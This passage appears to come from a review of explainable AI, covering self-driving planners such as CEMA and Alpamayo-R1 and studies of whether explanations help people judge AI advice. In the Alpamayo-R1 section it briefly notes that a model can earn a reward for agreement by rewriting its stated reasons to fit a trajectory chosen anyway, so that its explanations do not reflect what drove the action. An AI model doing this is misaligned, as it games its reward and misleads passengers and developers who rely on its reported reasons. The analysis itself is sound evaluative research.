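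In one test, the system's explanation for changing lanes was that the car would reach its goal sooner, because the vehicle ahead would be slower. When the user asked why it would be slower, the explanation was that the other vehicle was about to brake and turn right. Both kinds of explanation come from simulations of the same planner, so they are less likely to contradict each other than explanations from separate methods.

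CEMA doesn't need a structural causal model, which would be difficult to write for a busy road. But unlike Pearl's three steps, it doesn't preserve the particular circumstances of the event. It draws new behaviour for the other drivers in each simulation, so its answers describe what tends to happen from that moment on. It also relies on correlation across the simulations, so if every vehicle that turns right also brakes, the classifier can't separate the effects of the two on the car's decision to change lanes.

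In all four test scenarios, the causes CEMA selected agreed with explanations by IGP2's designers. CEMA still found the main causes in one scenario enlarged to 20 vehicles with 180 features in total, and its results changed little with fewer simulations.

For the comparison with people, 54 participants watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations from 1 to 5. For each scenario, they saw ten explanations from a pool of 30, made up of five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones. CEMA's explanations appeared in bold about half the time.

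The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's on average, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.21). When CEMA's weren't in bold, the human explanations scored 0.22 points lower, which was significant (p < 0.05). The first p-value is surprising because the reported standard error is 0.08, and an estimate twice its standard error normally has a p-value of about 0.05. Either way, CEMA did at least as well as the human writers. But those writers had only watched an animation and had to guess why the car acted as it did, so matching them shows that CEMA's explanations sound reasonable. The agreement with the designers is better evidence that the explanations are correct.

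### Rules as reasons

CEMA could use IGP2's separate rewards, but many learned planners have only copied human drivers and have no list of priorities to report. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, added one through further training. They took an existing network that generates trajectories and penalised it for breaking six rules: avoid collisions, stay in lane, obey the speed limit, stay within the car's physical abilities, drive smoothly and make progress. The training minimised

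loss = imitation error + 0.004 × Σ (weight × penalty)

Collision avoidance had the largest weight, 2.5, and progress came second with 1.5.

On a set of difficult simulated scenarios, the overall score rose from 68.9 to 70.6. The collision score rose from 87.0 to 92.1, while progress fell from 92.7 to 90.1. Extra training without the rules gave an overall score of only 69.2, so the rules themselves seem to have helped. On another test set, the rules made the car safer but reduced its overall score from 82.7 to 81.4.

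The planner explains each trajectory with six numbers, called rule pressures. The pressure for a rule depends on the gradient of its penalty, or how quickly the penalty would change if the trajectory changed slightly. Calculating the gradients directly would increase the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds. The team therefore trained a small extra network that estimates the pressures with no measurable delay. Its estimates gave the same leading rule as the exact calculation about 71 percent of the time.

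Ye and colleagues checked whether a high pressure was followed by the matching risk later in the simulated drive. The correlations were positive but modest, at 0.16 for collisions and 0.32 for progress on one test set. They fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the moments in each drive. The pressures therefore predict later risk to some extent.

These pressures are less convincing as reasons for the trajectory. When a plan satisfies a rule, the penalty and its gradient are both close to zero. Suppose the collision rule requires 3 metres of clearance. A plan that passes a cyclist at 2.5 metres will have a high collision pressure. A plan that swerves to leave 3.5 metres will have almost none, even though the purpose of the swerve is to avoid the cyclist. To understand the swerve, a passenger would need to know about the collision rule, which the plan already satisfies.

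The extra network also plays no part in choosing the trajectory, and Ye and colleagues leave tests by intervention to future work.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a reason before it plans. The developers found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were too vague to identify an action, such as advice to be careful. Others mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, and still others cited later events in the video, which the driver couldn't have known about.

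They designed a stricter procedure, called Chain of Causation. For a sudden event, it starts about half a second before the driver reacts:

1. Watch only the previous two seconds and note anything that might affect the decision, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
2. Watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes.
3. Write a short explanation that links the decision to causes from the first step.

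People labelled about a tenth of the examples, and language models labelled the rest in a similar way. To check the automatic labels, the developers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. Its answers matched human judgments 92 percent of the time.

The procedure prevents labellers from citing later events, but they still have to infer why the driver braked, and the reason may be something no camera recorded. The model therefore learns to give reasons that look right to an observer, although it gives them early enough to influence the trajectory.

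### How the text reaches the trajectory

Alpamayo's language model processes the camera images and recent motion, then writes its reasoning. It stores intermediate results for every token. A separate network, the action decoder, turns random noise into a trajectory of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the decoder uses the stored results from the matching layer of the language model.

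These stored results cover the images as well as the text, so the decoder can use the written reason, but it can also plan from the images and ignore the text. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as correctly reflected in the trajectory. The design is intended to achieve this but doesn't guarantee it. This layout may also explain an odd result from Panda and colleagues. In about 17 percent of cases, removing an object barely changed the language model's last token but still had a relatively large effect on the trajectory. The decoder could have picked up the change from the stored image results.

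Alpamayo-R1 tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and trajectory with reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of each and the agreement between them. It reports that this improved agreement by 37 percent and reasoning quality, as judged by another AI model, by 45 percent. Relative improvements are hard to interpret without a starting point. If half of the explanations had matched the trajectory before, 68.5 percent would match afterwards and nearly a third still would not. A model can also earn the reward for agreement by adjusting its text to suit a trajectory it would have produced anyway.

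The model also planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulation, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. These gains aren't evidence that the car acts on its stated reasons. Learning to write about pedestrians and traffic lights may give the network better internal representations, which would help the decoder even if it didn't use the finished text.

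### Swapping the text

*VLADriveBench* (2026) tests the link between Alpamayo's reasoning and its trajectory by replacing the reasoning with different text while keeping the images the same. The language model processes the new text as if it had written it, and the decoder produces a trajectory from the results. As a check on the method, reinserting the model's own text produced exactly the same trajectory.

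If text about yielding is replaced with text about a clear road, a decoder that uses the text should slow down less. If the trajectory stays the same, the text had no detectable influence on that decision. A close link between text and trajectory also carries a risk, because a decoder that follows its text faithfully will brake for a pedestrian the language model has made up.

The test covers the original model and Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same architecture. *VLADriveBench* describes reinforcement learning for agreement between text and action as new in version 1.5, although the earlier paper already reports such training. Results for one version may therefore not apply to another. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) is another attempt to test the link between reasoning and action by changing something and observing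 the effect.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) looks for mismatches while the car is driving. Its benchmark contains 150 pairs of texts and trajectories, which Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulations reconstructed from real drives. It assesses the reliability of the text separately from its agreement with the trajectory. This distinction is useful because a car can do exactly what its text describes even when the reason given in the text doesn't exist. The benchmark has no examples of pulling over or abandoning a manoeuvre, since the model's texts rarely or never mention them.

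### A pedestrian who appears only in the text

Suppose a car with such a model stops at a crossing, and the model writes that the car is yielding to a pedestrian beside a van. The text matches the trajectory, but a probe for pedestrians gives a probability of only 0.03. The probe has to use the activations for the images, since those for the text could represent a pedestrian just because the model has written the word.

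Further tests can show which part is wrong:

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the recorded images | There is a pedestrian | The probe missed a real person |
| Look at the recorded images | There is no pedestrian | The text is false |
| Replace the text with "the road is clear" | The car drives on | The false text caused the stop |
| Replace the text with "the road is clear" | The car still stops | Something else caused the stop |
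| Remove a red light from the images and run the model again | The car drives on | The red light caused the stop |

The cause of the stop matters to a developer. If the false text stopped the car, the language model needs correcting. If a red light stopped it, the car behaved properly and only its explanation was wrong, but the same fault could hide a bad decision later.

If false explanations were rare, an automatic alarm for such disagreements would have the same weakness as METR's clue detector. If the text mentioned a pedestrian at 1,000 stops, 20 times falsely, and the probe were right 95 percent of the time, the alarm would go off 68 times, but only 19 of those explanations would be false.

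The systems in this section cover different levels, and researchers have tested the agreement between them only in part:

| System | Concept composition | Counterfactual explanation | Decision rationale | Tests of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three driving networks with probes | Predicted positions of other vehicles | Edited predictions | None | Partial: editing predictions changed the decoded plan in 113 of 181 cases |
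| GTRS with a sparse autoencoder | Latents that researchers named by inspection | Latents switched off | Separate ratings for safety, progress and rules | Partial: latents affected ratings and driving, but the names remain unconfirmed |
| Alpamayo 1 with objects removed | Objects that a separate detector found | Edited images | Written reasons, which the study left aside | None between objects and written reasons |
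| CEMA with IGP2 | None, since it starts from known vehicle positions | Simulated traffic | Time, collisions, comfort and reaching the goal | Partial: causes agreed with the designers' explanations in four scenarios |
| Planner with six rules | None | None | Rule pressures | Partial: pressures correlated modestly with later risks, with no test by intervention |
| Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 | Objects mentioned in the text | Replaced text | Written reasons | Text and trajectory: yes, through consistency scores and replaced text |

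## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can accurately describe what a system did and still be useless to the person who reads it. A passenger might misunderstand it, or understand it but trust the car no more or less than before. Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out whether they help. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes a review that looked for such tests in more than 18,000 papers and often found none.

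### What to measure

DARPA's program measured each AI model's accuracy and five aspects of its explanations, which Gunning and Aha list. The last column below applies these measures to an invented case in which an analyst, advised by an AI system, watches video clips and decides whether each one shows people loading a truck.

| Measure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria set in advance | Specialists check it against a list |
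| Satisfaction | How complete, accurate and useful users find it | The analyst rates it |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict its behaviour | The analyst predicts the system's answers for new clips |
| Task performance | Whether users do their job better | The share of clips the analyst gets right |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system | How often the analyst accepts correct advice and wrong advice |

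Teams could also test whether users were able to find and correct the system's errors, which DARPA treated as extra credit.

The program's psychologists expected a good explanation to improve the user's mental model, which would improve performance and lead to appropriate trust. In practice, these measures can diverge. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching academic papers with reviewers. Most people who saw highlighted text thought it was helpful, and it made them more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse. In a DARPA study that Turek mentions, radiologists were better at predicting whether an algorithm would diagnose a collapsed lung than at identifying the condition themselves.

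A developer who relies on ratings alone could therefore choose a harmful explanation. Yet *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found that 60 of 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, while the others used interviews and observation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 23 studies that measured task performance and only two that measured reliance.

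Reliance is a matter of what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use the switch percentage, which Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, describe as how often people abandon their own answer for the system's. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice:

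weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. To tell whether relying on the advice was sensible, researchers need to calculate either measure separately for correct and incorrect advice.

### Running a study

A study of the three levels of explanation could follow this procedure:

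1. State the decision that the explanation should improve, and what counts as a good decision.
2. Recruit people who make that kind of decision.
3. Choose some cases in which the system is right and some in which it is wrong.
4. Assign people at random to groups that see different explanations.
5. For each case, record the person's own answer, show the advice and any explanation, and record their final answer.
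6. Show new cases without explanations, and ask people to predict what the system will do.
7. Ask for ratings at the end.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes the first step more exact by requiring researchers to specify what the person doesn't know, what information they receive, what they can do, and how good each outcome would be. It also suggests a pilot study without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply what people lack.

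Specialists are scarce and expensive, which makes it hard to test explanations with them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* points out that researchers often test general users even when the real decision requires expertise.

Asking people to answer on their own first can also affect the results. It makes them think before they see the advice, which may reduce over-reliance. If users of the finished product won't answer first, the study could make the product look safer than it is.

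DARPA's evaluation plan had four experimental conditions, and the three levels fit into it easily:

| DARPA condition | System | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The best available system that can't explain itself | None |
| Without explanation | The explainable system | None |
| Partial explanation | The explainable system | One level, with a separate group for each |
| With explanation | The explainable system | All three levels |

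This makes six groups. Comparing the "with" and "without" groups isolates the effect of the explanation, because both use the same system. A buyer would care more about the comparison with the control group, since an explainable system may be less accurate to begin with. The partial groups show whether three levels are better than one. Reading all three takes longer, so researchers should also record the time.

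Such a study needs a lot of people. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

people per group = 16 / d²

where d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, in standard deviations. This gives them about an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size. For a medium difference of 0.5, they need 64 people per group, or 384 in total. For a small difference of 0.2, they need 400 per group, or 2,400 in total.

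### When the advice is wrong

Suppose that without an explanation, the analyst accepts 70 percent of the system's correct advice and 40 percent of its wrong advice. An explanation raises these figures to 85 and 60 percent. The question has only two possible answers, so the analyst is right whenever they reject wrong advice, and wrong whenever they reject correct advice. If the system is right with probability s,

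accuracy = s × (correct advice accepted) + (1 − s) × (1 − wrong advice accepted)

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy if the system is right 50% of the time | 65% | 62.5% |

The same explanation helps people with one system and harms them with the other. It has no net effect when a system is right about 57 percent of the time.

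Even the improvement from 68 to 76 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanation made the analyst slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The gap between the analyst's acceptance rates for the two fell from 30 points to 25. Accuracy rose only because the analyst accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. Accepting all of the advice would have given 80 percent accuracy. To beat that while accepting 85 percent of the correct advice, the analyst would have to accept less than 40 percent of the wrong advice.

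A study would miss all this if it reported only overall accuracy, or if the system were hardly ever wrong during the test. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that a typical experiment gives each person 30 cases. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, only six of those cases would involve wrong advice, and a single decision would change a person's acceptance rate for such advice by 17 points.

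Researchers can include more wrong advice, measure both acceptance rates, and use the formula to estimate accuracy for a more reliable system. But people who see a system fail half the time will probably become more sceptical of it, so their acceptance rates may not apply to a system that rarely fails.

### What the DARPA program concluded

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example through online work platforms. Turek's slides from 2021 list the main lessons:

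- People prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- An explanation improves performance only if the task is difficult enough for people to need it.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Results can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raises trust significantly more than explanations alone.

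In work at UC Berkeley, people gave a self-driving system written rules, which increased trust in the system and made its driving safer. The extra trust may be justified, since a system that follows advice changes its behavior.

The third point is compatible with the analyst's case, in which the explanation made wrong advice more convincing, although the two seem to conflict. An explanation that shows the system mistook a painted advertisement for a pedestrian exposes this mistake, but one that only gives plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion may hide the error. The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons, so readers can't tell how often each happened.

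DARPA originally planned to have the teams compete on common problems in the second phase, but the program instead let them explore a wider range of tasks, according to the retrospective by Gunning and colleagues. As a result, nobody could directly compare UCLA's three levels with, for example, the causal narratives of Charles River Analytics. The evaluators developed a scoring system for the studies themselves, covering the choice of task, users, hypothesis and analysis, among other things.

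The program also failed to turn psychological theories of explanation into a working computer model, though it did produce descriptive models. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, and that evaluating a system often requires several kinds of measure. They thought systems that automatically adapt their explanations to a wide range of users were still a long way off.

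### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across different tasks, researchers often use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a slight correction for small samples. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, in which about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. There, a negative value means that the combination of human and AI did worse than whatever it was compared with.

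The largest recent analysis is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers about generative AI:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first result means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. The second means that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This second result rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with values of 0.64 and −0.23.

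People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). But Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations helped people judge the advice. An explanation that only persuaded people to accept more advice from a very accurate system would produce the same result, as it did for the analyst.

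AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each main stage and used a second AI agent for wider checks. They acknowledge that the two kinds of agent could make similar mistakes.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, Haag (2026) examined whether explanations add anything to the advice itself. People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

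Showing people how confident the AI is may work as well as explaining its predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with confidence scores alone.

### Why the results differ

*Explanations are a Means to an End* re-examined two earlier experiments. It estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only people's own answers, and how much better it could do with the explanations as well. In one experiment, people had to identify deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the explanations in that experiment, because they contained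 little information that people's own answers didn't already reflect.

People may also need practice. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most involved a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only 10 studies included conditions with feedback. They then compared the performance of people and AI together with that of whichever was better alone:

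| Condition | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A credible interval is a range that probably contains the true value. The first interval includes zero, so the benefit of explanations with feedback is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that feedback makes a difference when people receive explanations. Berger and colleagues found no clear sign that it did when people received no explanations.

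Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people which explanations accompany good advice. For example, an analyst might learn that the system is usually wrong when it cites a vehicle's shadow. This is plausible, but none of the 74 studies compared groups with and without feedback, so the studies that offered it may have used tasks on which people and AI work well together anyway. However, when Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors that the earlier meta-analysis had considered, the direction of the effects stayed the same.

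Feedback on a decision also depends on the task. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a passenger whose car stops for a possible pedestrian may never learn what would have happened if it hadn't stopped.

### Reducing over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves. Others use explanations or statements of confidence to help people judge how reliable the system is.

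Dorsch and Moll review experiments in which people predicted someone's income from details such as education, age and occupation. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, a plain statement of the model's confidence helped people decide when to follow it. A chart of how much each detail contributed to the prediction was less effective. Neither made people more accurate overall, because the model tended to be unsure about the same cases that people found difficult, so those who doubted its prediction often had no better answer.

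In another study, Le and colleagues showed people what would have changed the model's confidence. For example, its confidence would have dropped sharply if the person the prediction was about had been divorced instead of married. Compared with no explanation, these counterfactual explanations made participants more accurate and more likely to switch to the model's answer. As the analyst's case shows, both could happen even if people had become worse at spotting wrong advice, so separate figures for correct and wrong advice would be useful.

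A remedy from the first group comes from Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. They adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s, for people assessing an AI that plays a strategy game. Someone first explains the game and the AI's objective. For each decision under review, participants then:

1. predict what should happen
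2. describe what did happen
3. look at the explanation and say why it happened
4. write down what they would change

At the end, they draw conclusions from all the decisions together.

In a later experiment, one group used this procedure and another saw the same explanations without it. The first group found significantly more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and significantly more of the flaws they reported were real. Dodge and colleagues suspect that predicting first kept people from passively agreeing with the AI, but they didn't test that step separately. The procedure takes too long for a passenger to complete at every stop, so it suits a developer or an operator deciding whether to use a system at all.

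Making explanations more persuasive does not solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation, but lower among those whose explanations were designed to be either more persuasive or less persuasive. This analysis was exploratory, but it supports Dazeley and colleagues' warning about training a system on users' approval.

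People who pay attention to explanations may be able to use them to notice a system's errors. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), participants predicted whether a system would answer questions about pictures correctly. Those who said they relied more on the explanations tended to predict better when the system was wrong. This may be partly because careful people are more likely both to read explanations and to make good predictions.

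### Comparing the levels

No published experiment appears to have tested concept compositions, counterfactual explanations and decision rationales separately and together on one task. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* counts five studies with "multilevel" explanations, but those levels correspond to how expert the user is. At least four experiments have compared explanations that roughly match two of the three levels:

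| Experiment | People | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, strategy game | 124 | What the agent responded to, its expected rewards, both, or neither | People with both described the agent significantly better than people with neither, but nobody predicted it consistently well |
| Akula and colleagues, CX-ToM | 17 per group | Important concepts, or the concept changes that would alter the label | Non-experts scored 49.7% with the first and 69.1% with the second |
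| Nashed and Goldman, highway driving | 189 | Causes in the current situation, or in the car's rewards | People preferred causes in the situation |
| Young, Lian and colleagues, guide robot | 12 | Obstacles, or obstacles and the planned route | Adding the route made no significant difference after correction |

Only the strategy-game experiment tested each kind of explanation alone as well as both together, but its first kind was a saliency map, which doesn't name concepts. Dodge and colleagues, who include the same researchers, summarise the result as no clear winner. Only the combination was significantly better than no explanation, which doesn't show that it was better than the reward bars alone. With 31 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is large for this kind of research.

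Dodge and colleagues wondered whether the agent was part of the problem, since it was model-free. They built a second agent that plans by searching through possible future moves, and showed 11 people its search tree. Another 11 saw a version without predictions of the future. The first group made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the second. The groups were small, and the study measured what people said, not whether they made better decisions. But the result suggests that people can make more use of a decision rationale when the system plans ahead.

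Comparisons across separate experiments are less direct. Haag compared three types of explanation (the importance of each input, counterfactuals, and similar examples) and found that the type alone made no significant difference to performance. None of the three is a decision rationale, and the tasks varied so much that a real difference could have been hard to detect. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar where researchers worked on reusable experimental designs that would make such comparisons easier.

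Dorsch and Moll propose a different set of three for systems that advise people: reasons, counterfactuals and confidence. They argue that people already exchange these when deciding together, and that the income experiments support each of them. But those experiments tested different explanations on different groups, so they can't show whether someone who receives all three decides better than someone told only how confident the system is.
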